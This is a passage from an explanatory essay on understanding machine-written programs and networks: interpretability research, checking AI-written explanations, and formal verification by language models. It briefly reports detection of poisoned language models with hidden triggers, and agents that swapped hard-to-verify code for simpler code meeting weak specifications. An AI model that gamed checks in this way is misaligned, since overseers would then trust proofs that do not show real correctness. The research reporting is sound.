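    # complained when using a voucher cost them free delivery.
    return goods + delivery - voucher
```

A customer who buys items for £30 and £25 with a £10 voucher pays 55 + 0 - 10, or £45. The next version has meaningless names and no comment, and somebody has also made a mistake in it:

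```python
def f(p, v):
    a = sum(p)
    b = 0 if a >= 50 else 5
    return a - b - v
```

Readers can still predict what this returns, but they will have trouble finding the fault, because nothing about `a - b - v` looks wrong. With the original names, the line would be `goods - delivery - voucher`, and most people would notice that it subtracts the £5 delivery charge instead of adding it.

Good names help less if the parts of a program are tangled together. This version gives the same answers as the original as long as no price is negative:

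```python
def amount_due(prices, voucher):
    due = 5 - voucher
    left = 50
    for price in prices:
        if 0 < left <= price:
            due = due - 5
        left = left - price
        due = due + price
    return due
```

The bill is now harder to predict. In the original, a reader can add up the goods, work out the delivery charge and then forget how they got it. In this version they have to keep track of both `due` and `left` through every item, and most people would need paper to do that for a forty-item order.

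If the original loses only its comment, people can still predict its output and find most faults, but they can no longer change it safely. A programmer tidying the code that handles vouchers might notice that someone who pays £45 for goods gets free delivery, think this is a mistake, and compare `goods - voucher` with 50 instead. The same order would then cost £50, and the complaints would start again.

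Length alone can make a program hard to understand. The shop could replace the delivery rule with a list of the charge for every amount below £50, in one-penny steps. Each of the 5,000 lines would be clear, but if one listed a charge of £50 instead of £5, someone reading 400 lines an hour could take more than twelve hours to find it.

Better names and cleaner separation mainly help with code that is hard to read. In a large system, clean separation also lets several people each understand a part, so that together they understand the whole. Recording the reasons for design decisions helps when nobody would otherwise know why a system is built as it is. None of these can do much for a program that has no shorter explanation, because there is no rule like "free from £50" that could replace the list.

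### Source code and weights

A neural network is also a program whose contents a machine chose, and it is more like the results of program search than like code written by a language model. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, have almost no room for the names, parts and reasons that source code can contain.

A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. A network can use one such unit to find the larger of two numbers, a and b:

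b + max(0, a − b)

If a is 7 and b is 4, this gives 4 + 3, or 7. If a is 2, it gives 4 + 0. But training has no preference for tidy numbers, and could just as well arrive at

b + 0.4 × max(0, 2.5a − 2.5b)

which always gives the same answer. With one unit, this is a small puzzle. Large networks have billions of weights, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated calculations.

One participant in an online discussion about AI safety doubted that code would be much easier to understand than a neural network for a task of the same difficulty. The participant thought that 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names would be easier to understand than a network that classifies images using 100 million weights, but not by a lot, even if both did the same job. Just reading the Python at 400 lines an hour would take more than six years of full-time work.

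The other side of the discussion replied that people can prove things about code more easily, and can have a computer rewrite it into a clearer form without changing what it does. These advantages are real but limited. A program that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object must contain a lot of information about what they look like, and no rewriting will make that short. The comparison uses invented numbers, so it can't show how big the difference would be, but it does show that translating a network into Python could produce a program that is hard to read, too long for anyone to grasp, and perhaps impossible to explain more briefly.

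### Turning a network back into code

Chris Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, was much more hopeful. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes his idea as something like compilation in reverse. Olah thought that, with enough effort, researchers could turn a network into understandable code that was faithful to the network. The code might be as big as the Linux kernel. The post is Hubinger's interpretation, but Olah commented that it described his views pretty accurately.

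Olah based this on his experience with networks that classify images. Their units often seemed to respond to meaningful things, so he thought people could understand the whole network if they were willing to inspect every unit. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* also reports his guess that the concepts in more powerful networks would become clearer up to about human level, then stay clear but become more alien. In the comments, he said that a Go program probably has concepts human players lack, and he hoped people could learn them with effort. Until they did, anyone writing out the program as code would be unable to give its variables meaningful names.

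The comparison with Linux is less reassuring than it sounds. The kernel had more than 25 million lines in 2019, which would take one person over 30 years of full-time reading at 400 lines an hour. People manage because thousands work on it, each knows some part, and they have kept decades of discussion about why it is built as it is. Reverse compilation would turn hard-to-read weights into code, but it wouldn't supply the people or the discussion, so nobody would understand the system as a whole.

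Daniel Filan saw promise in this kind of research, but in a later review of the post he pointed out that a network may use simple concepts that are still hard to recover from its weights, just as neuroscientists can't read people's everyday concepts off their brain cells. He also didn't expect inspecting every unit by hand to work for much larger networks.

### What "faithful" means

Wei Dai questioned whether reverse compilation could turn a neural network into "faithful" code. He didn't see how the code could always give exactly the same output as the network, because a network calculates with continuous quantities and code like the Linux kernel works in discrete steps. If "faithful" meant only that the code captures everything important, he wasn't sure how that could work either.

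Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team but was speaking for himself, replied that faithfulness is a matter of degree. His working definition was that people should be able to replace the network with the readable version without losing any accuracy. Researchers could round weights or remove ones that made no difference, but he didn't want just an approximation. He also disputed that numerical code is alien to people, because they already understand many numerical methods.

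Goh's definition allows a replacement to disagree with the original network even when the two are equally accurate. Suppose each gets 95 of 100 test images right, but they fail on different images. They then disagree about ten images. A replacement has to reproduce the network's mistakes to explain them, so someone who wants to find out why the network got a particular image wrong could learn nothing from studying this replacement.

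Faithful code can also be harder to follow than code that merely gets the right answers. Researchers have found that small networks trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2, use a kind of trigonometry. In simplified form, the network chooses the hour c that makes

cos(2π(9 + 5 − c)/12)

as large as possible, and the best choice is 2. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 12`, which gives the remainder after dividing by 12. That line explains the answers perfectly and says nothing about how the network gets them.

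### Extracting programs from small networks

Dai suggested trying reverse compilation on a toy network first. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did something close to this automatically. They trained small networks that read a list one item at a time and carry a few numbers forward between steps. Their program then simplified each network and looked for whole numbers encoded in the values it carried. For example, 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are each 0.2 plus a whole-number multiple of 1.5, so a network that uses them may be storing 1, 2, 4 and 5. The program then searched for the simplest formulas that fitted how these whole numbers changed, and wrote the formulas in Python.

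This worked for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the success rate applies only to networks that always gave the right answer in testing. GPT-4 Turbo, given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30 of the tasks. The extraction program solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, including adding two binary numbers, for which it produced the usual method of carrying a 1. It failed on finding the largest number so far, which is the loop in the temperature function `report`. Some networks were too noisy to yield exact whole numbers, and others used quantities that weren't whole numbers.

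One task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Without the simplification step, the extraction produced this program, slightly condensed here:

```python
a = 198; b = -11; c = -3; d = 483; e = 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = (-b + c + 190,
                     b - c - d - e + x + 480,
                     b - e + 8,
                     -b + e - x + 472,
                     a + b - e - 187)
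    ys.append(-d + 483)
```

With the simplification, it produced this one:

```python
a = b = c = d = e = 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
    ys.append(a + b + c + d + e)
```

Both programs give the right totals. In the second, each number moves along one place when a new one arrives, and a reader who wants to total the last four numbers instead can delete `+ e` from the last line. It is hard to see what to delete from the first. Its constants 198 and 483 have no purpose and come from the arbitrary way the network stored its numbers. Code can therefore be correct and short but still hard to read because it follows how the network stores numbers too closely. In this case, the simplification uncovered a shorter explanation.

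Researchers have since studied transformers, the networks behind language models. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute. Their method separates Dai's two meanings of "faithful". It first produces a program that, under one simplifying assumption, gives exactly the same output as the network. But this program needs a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. If each layer tripled the number of routes, a ten-layer network would have 59,049.

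The method then removes whatever it can without changing the answers much, and replaces learned tables with simple operations where possible. Huang and colleagues call the result faithful if it matches the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. That may be enough to identify the algorithm a network uses, but it is a loose standard for finding rare faults because the program could differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

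The results were often short programs that a person could follow, such as one that finds the most common symbol by counting. The method worked for networks that could also handle longer inputs than those in their training, but not for networks that couldn't, perhaps because they had never learned a simple rule that a program could express. All the networks were small and trained on artificial tasks. *Weights to Code* (2026) instead extracts readable programs from a "Discrete Transformer", a network designed for the purpose.

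### A network that a language model wrote

In 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write a working neural network weight by weight, without training it or running any code. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this with a small version of the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. They then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of Astra's networks back into Python. The two models worked separately and could analyse the weights with code, but they weren't allowed to run the network or simulate the game.

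Both succeeded within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested, and the two models gave the same account of how it played. In the first layer, two units compute the ball's direction and another four compute where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle to that spot. The network ignores the bricks. The models also translated much weaker networks without correcting their mistakes, as someone looking for a fault would need.

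This is close to what Olah hoped for, but the network was an easy case. Astra had apparently worked out a set of rules and then written them as weights, so there was a program to recover. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero, and those leading into the second layer were so large that that layer's units acted as on/off switches. A network trained on the game in the ordinary way used nearly all of its weights, most of them small.

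Networks produced by training were much harder to explain. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could mostly tell from the weights where things were on the board but not how the game worked. They also gave it small language models that had been poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appears. Astra picked out the poisoned model in 10 of 10 attempts when the poisoning happened during the original training, and in 7 of 10 when it happened afterwards. A repairer would also need to know what the fault was, but Astra never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour.

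The researchers also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short set of rules. Its networks got about 50 per cent right. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82 per cent right, and a trained network of the same size gets 97. This fits the suspicion that trained networks get some of their ability from many small adjustments that neither people nor models can yet restate as a program.

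### Checking an explanation written by AI

Most people who ask a model about a program want an explanation in English, or at least in code they can read. Decompilers, which try to turn machine code back into source code, show how such an explanation can go wrong. Traditional decompilers produce code that is much harder to follow than the original. According to *Decaf* (2026), decompilers based on language models produce readable code with meaningful names, but it may do something different from the original program or not run at all. A reader who judged only by clarity would prefer the language model's version even when it was wrong.

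If the explanation is code, people can run it alongside the original on many inputs and compare the results. *Faultless* (2026) goes further and checks whether a decompiler's output is equivalent to the program it came from. But these checks cover only behaviour, so they don't detect misleading names. A decompiler that receives gcc's nine bytes could return a function called `sum` that adds `a` and `b`, or one called `price_with_tax` that adds `price` and `tax`. Both are equivalent to the original, but the second would mislead readers if the program used the function to count chairs.

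An explanation in English takes more work to check. One way is to give it to a second model that can't see the code, have that model write the program, and compare the two programs. Suppose the explanation of `amount_due` is "orders under £50 pay £5 for delivery, and vouchers reduce the bill". The second model might subtract the voucher before checking whether the order is under £50. For £55 of goods and a £10 voucher, its program would then charge £50 instead of £45, which shows that the explanation left out when to apply the voucher.

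Another way is to change the code and ask for a new explanation. For example, replacing `>=` with `>` removes free delivery from an order of exactly £50. A model that still describes delivery as "free from £50" is probably relying on what such functions usually do. Neither method can check the reason for a rule. The model that read the version without a comment might write that the shop ignores vouchers to keep the calculation simple, and no test could show that this was wrong.

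AI-written explanations can help most with code that is hard to read. When nobody understands a system as a whole, they help only if people study the explanations and somebody has recorded the reasons behind the system's design. They are risky when a program has no explanation shorter than the program itself, because a model may supply a neat explanation that isn't true.

### Accuracy and confidence

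A faithful explanation is still of little use if it only makes readers feel better informed. There is some evidence of this from outside programming. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Their study used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, whereas someone reading about a program can at least check the explanation against the code.

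In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, most of the students at least once gave an answer that matched the task description when the code did something else. An explanation from a model could mislead people in the same way. Asking the model further questions may help, as it seemed to for two developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

To separate accuracy from confidence, researchers could give some readers a correct explanation, others a subtly wrong one and others none, then ask everyone to predict outputs and say how sure they are. Suppose readers get 60 per cent right without an explanation, 80 per cent with a correct one and 40 per cent with a wrong one. If three-quarters of a model's explanations are correct, the average with explanations is

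0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent

so they help overall. But if the model is wrong mostly about the strangest code, readers will do worse on exactly the programs they most need help with. If they are equally confident in both kinds of explanation, they also won't know when to go back and read the code.

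## Whether tests and proofs can replace understanding

Sometimes people can trust a program's answer without any explanation of the program. If a machine-written program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can check this by multiplying. Few answers are so easy to check. To check a payroll program's list of payments, somebody would have to do the payroll again. People who use such a program without understanding it need another reason to trust it, which they usually get by testing it or proving something about it.

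### What tests leave open

Here is a function for finding leap years. `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4.

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, and its tests check 1999, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It passes all four but is wrong about 2100, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Testing 2000 didn't reveal the missing rule because 2000 is divisible by 400. A programmer who has forgotten the rule won't think to test 2100, and a model that writes both the function and its tests can leave the rule out of both.

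Testing every input is practical only when there are few of them. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer that runs a million tests a second can test them all in 72 minutes. For a function of two such numbers, a computer a thousand times faster would need almost 600 years.

Testers can instead pick inputs at random and estimate how often the program fails. If it fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing n random tests is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent, so a tester who sees 3,000 passes can be fairly confident that the program fails less than once in a thousand uses. This works only if the tests resemble the inputs that people will give the program. It doesn't work against attackers, who look for the rare inputs that random testing misses. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues,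 2025) gives the example of Shellshock, a security hole in the Unix program Bash that nobody discovered for 25 years.

### Proving that a sorting routine works

Formal verification can cover every input, but it needs an exact specification. For a sorting routine, an obvious requirement is that the output is in order. This program meets it:

```python
def sort(items):
    return []
```

An empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to have the same items as the input. If the input is a and the output is b, the full specification is:

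- b[i] ≤ b[i+1] for every position i except the last
- for every value v, b contains v exactly as many times as a does

Each value must appear as many times in b as in a. If b only had to contain the same values, a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and lose an item.

Neither line mentions a method of sorting, so the same specification applies to a textbook routine and to something a search found. A simple routine takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in a new list. To prove that it works, someone can use the statement "after k steps, the new list is in order and has the same items as the first k items of the input":

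- At the start, k is 0 and the new list is empty, so the statement is true.
- If it is true after k steps, it stays true after the next one, because the program puts the new item after everything smaller and before everything bigger.
- After the last step, k is the length of the input, and the statement has become the specification.

Programmers call such a statement a loop invariant. This short argument covers lists of every length, which no set of tests could do.

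Software checks the proofs. In Dafny, a language designed for verification, a programmer writes the specification and invariants next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. Verus does much the same for Rust. Lean is a programming language in which people can also write complete proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Writing proofs used to take so long that few people tried. The engineers who verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The post describes writing a Lean program to read files in the Zstandard compression format. For one of the tables the program builds, the format's published description gives three sample outputs to test against. The author also stated four properties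 that the table must have for every input the routine accepts, and language models proved them in about 20 minutes, after rewriting some of the code to make the proof easier. The post argues that once the statement being proved is right, the proof's contents hardly matter as long as the proof exists. If so, a proof that nobody can follow is much less of a problem than a program that nobody can follow.

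### Programs that come with a proof

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so the person who runs a program doesn't have to be the one who proves anything about it. George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed that the supplier of a program should also supply the proof. It works like this:

1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as a rule about which parts of memory a program may read.
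2. The supplier compiles the program and writes a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's computer works out from the machine code what the supplier had to prove, and checks the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs at full speed, with no further safety checks.

The user has to trust the policy and a simple checker, but not the supplier or the compiler. Tampering doesn't help an attacker, because a changed program will usually no longer match its proof, and if it still does, it is still safe. Necula and Lee's earlier paper, *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, suggested this as a way for an operating system to accept code from strangers.

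One of Necula's examples is an assembly function, optimised by hand, that adds up the numbers in a list. Before the function reads an item, it checks that the address of the rest of the list isn't zero, since zero marks the end. The proof uses this check to show that the function may read from that address. The proof shows that the function is safe to run, but not that it adds correctly, because the policy requires only that it reads permitted memory and that its result, if it finishes, is a whole number. A function that always returned 0 would also pass, and so would one that ran forever.

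This suits machine-written programs well, because the user's work stays the same however strange the machine code is, even if the supplier is a search algorithm or a language model.

### Verified compilers

Anyone who relies on a proof about source code also relies on the compiler to translate that code correctly. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) describes how Leroy used Coq both to write CompCert, a C compiler, and to prove that its output preserves the meaning of the C source. Safety properties proved about the C program therefore also hold for the compiled code.

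Researchers first proved a compiler correct in 1967, before CompCert existed, but that compiler translated only arithmetic expressions, according to CompCert's *Context and motivations*. Compilers suit this approach because they are "complicated programs with a simple specification", Leroy (2011) wrote in *Verifying a compiler*. If compilation succeeds, the output must do what the source program prescribes. But this simple specification still depends on an exact account of what every C program means. Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that producing a realistic account was an early challenge.

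### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers only part of a system, and it depends on the software underneath working correctly. When researchers tested the CompCert compiler with random C programs, they found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in an unverified part. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports this result and describes a similar one for a program written by AI.

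That program is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. De Moura (2026) reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had translated zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct. The kirancodes.me post describes a test in which a Claude agent, given the code without its proofs and documentation, attacked it with more than 105 million test runs. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but a 156-byte file could crash the unverified part that reads ZIP archives. The agent also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses.

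One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte gives back the original. That would also be true of two functions that returned the data unchanged. To rule them out, the specification must also require something else, such as that the output follows the zlib format.

Proof checkers have faults too. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Lean seemed to accept a tiny proof of the theorem. The proof used an operation that takes a piece of a text. For a one-character piece from far beyond the text's end, Lean's logical definition of the operation gave an empty piece, while the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The fault wasn't in Lean's kernel, and the trick worked only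 because the proof relied on trusting compiled code, an extra assumption that Lean lists on request. People can rely on proofs without reading them, but they need to know which assumptions to allow.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that can make all of this sound impossible. He proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others don't. The theorem covers properties like "always returns a list in order", but not "has fewer than 100 lines", which concerns a program's text rather than its behaviour.

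The reason goes back to Turing's result that no method can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. Suppose somebody had a checker that could always tell whether a function returns 0 for every input. To find out whether a program `p` stops, they could write

```python
def q(x):
    p()
    return 0
```

and give `q` to the checker. If `p` stops, `q` returns 0 for every input. If `p` runs forever, `q` never returns anything. The checker would therefore reveal whether `p` stops, and no checker can do that for every `p`.

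Rice's theorem rules out a tool that could take any program and always report correctly whether it would ever do something harmful. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program, such as the sorting routine above. The Busy Beaver Challenge settled whether each five-state machine halts, even though no method can do this for all machines. A practical checker can also leave a program undecided, or reject every program that comes without a proof, as Necula's does. It will then fail to approve some correct programs, but an agent can often write another version that is easier to prove correct.

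### How well language models write verified code

Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages from the failed ones. In 2025, success rates were 82 per cent in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

VeriContest, a collection of programming-competition problems in Rust released in May 2026, separately tests a model's ability to write code, specifications and proofs. With one attempt at each problem, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code from a description 92 per cent of the time and a good specification 48 per cent of the time. Given both the code and the specification, it wrote a valid proof only 14 per cent of the time. It did all three from the description alone for 5 per cent of the problems.

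By October, proofs no longer seemed to be the hard part. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated all 1,007 problems into 1,325 Lean theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The researchers were testing their own company's product. They also allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem, so the results aren't comparable with GPT-5.5's single attempts. In a second experiment, they tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten, but it may have seen those proofs in training. In both experiments, the model started from expert-reviewed specifications.

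Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turned 43 real projects into Lean exercises with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The best agent used GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting and had 90 minutes per project. It met 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, because many of the remaining proofs depended on facts about several parts of a program at once. Its typical project had 65 lines of program and 1,077 lines of proof. In a few cases, agents replaced a method that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications.

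A high success rate can also be poor evidence that programs are correct. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, repeated another team's method for producing verified code, this time with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for one set of simple tasks, but 94.7 per cent of those had no postcondition, which is a statement of what must be true when a function finishes. Dafny had proved only more basic things about them, such as that they would stop. The method's instructions hadn't asked for postconditions, so the models weren't wrong to omit them, but people who saw only the 99.1 per cent would think the programs were correct.

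A postcondition can also be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the largest number in a list, with a postcondition that the result is at least 0. A function that always returns 0 satisfies that postcondition. The team's system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, yet between 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs failed hidden tests.

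Specifications often leave out speed as well. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems and 28 per cent of the hard ones. When the researchers translated the 52 programs into Python and ran the competition's tests, 44 were too slow, two ran out of memory and six passed. Python probably made some of them slower, but in any language, a proof that a program gives the right answer doesn't show whether it runs fast enough.

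### Whether people can judge a specification

The main objection to relying on proofs is that someone must still understand the specification. If a model also writes the specification, people may approve one that is wrong.

In July 2026, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues) tested how well people can do this. The participants were 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions with a description and a postcondition that a language model had written, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They recognised 73.9 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49.0 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected by chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether or not they had judged correctly. More experienced programmers did no better.

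Suppose a model writes 100 postconditions and 20 of them are wrong. At these rates, a reviewer would accept 59 of the 80 correct ones and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15 per cent of the accepted postconditions would be wrong, and the reviewer would have rejected 21 correct ones.

Some postconditions came with a comment in English. Comments did not significantly affect accuracy overall, even when they described the postcondition exactly. People did worse with comments that left out one of the postcondition's requirements than with exact ones, and these incomplete comments made them more confident than no comment did.

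The hardest example was a function that returns the items two lists have in common, in order and without duplicates. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, it returns 1. The incorrect postcondition rejects this answer because it counts the repeated 1 in the first list twice. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw it noticed that it was wrong. In this study, a postcondition was correct if it never rejected a right answer, even if it also accepted wrong ones. The correct version, which 92 per cent accepted, requires every returned item to be in both lists and the result to be in order without duplicates, so a function that always returned an empty list would meet it, like the empty sorting program.

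Participants also rated how completely each postcondition described its function. For the correct postconditions, these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a separate measure of how many bugs each would catch. Models have trouble with completeness too. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions in at most 17 per cent of cases in Python and 43 per cent in Java.

The postconditions in Kaufman and colleagues' study came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. That wouldn't make people better at finding the ones that remain. Testing the specification itself may help more. VeriContest does this by giving each specification some right answers, which it must accept, and some deliberately wrong ones, which it must reject. For sorting 3, 1, 2, a tester could try the right answer, 1, 2, 3, and a wrong one, an empty list.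 If the specification accepts both, the tester can tell it is too weak without reading any logic. But somebody has to think of the wrong answers, so this method has the same weakness as the leap-year tests.

### When a specification is shorter than the program

People who favour verification can reply that a specification is usually much shorter than the program, so there is less to understand. This is a good reply for programs that do something simple in a complicated way. Sorting, for example, has the same two-line specification however long or strange the routine is. A slow, simple program can also serve as the specification for a fast one, which must always give the same answers. A safety policy like Necula's leaves even less to understand, because people write it once and use it for any number of programs.

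The reply is weaker for ordinary functions. One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a number, and its specification is about as long as the code. Ye and colleagues needed between three and four specifications for each function in their projects, and their checks exposed errors that manual review had missed. The statement that language models proved for the Zstandard program is ten lines of dense logic, and readers can't judge it without knowing how the format works.

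For some software, a complete specification would be no shorter than the program, or nobody could write one:

- Payroll, tax and benefits programs consist largely of rules and exceptions, and a specification would have to repeat them.
- A program that exchanges files with an old banking system has to reproduce that system's oddities one by one.
- A program that recognises cats in photographs has no known specification except a large collection of examples.
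- Whether a screen is easy to use depends on the people who use it.

Like the payroll programs, the online shop's delivery function `amount_due` would have a specification that nearly repeats its code. The rule would be that delivery costs £5 unless the goods come to at least £50 before any voucher. A proof would show that the code follows this rule, but not that the rule is what the shop wants.

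People can still prove short statements about part of what such a program does, for example that no bill is ever negative. An attempt to prove this about `amount_due` would fail, because a customer who buys a £3 item with a £10 voucher gets a bill of £3 + £5 − £10, or −£2. Somebody at the shop would then have to decide whether to pay the customer £2, charge nothing or refuse the voucher.
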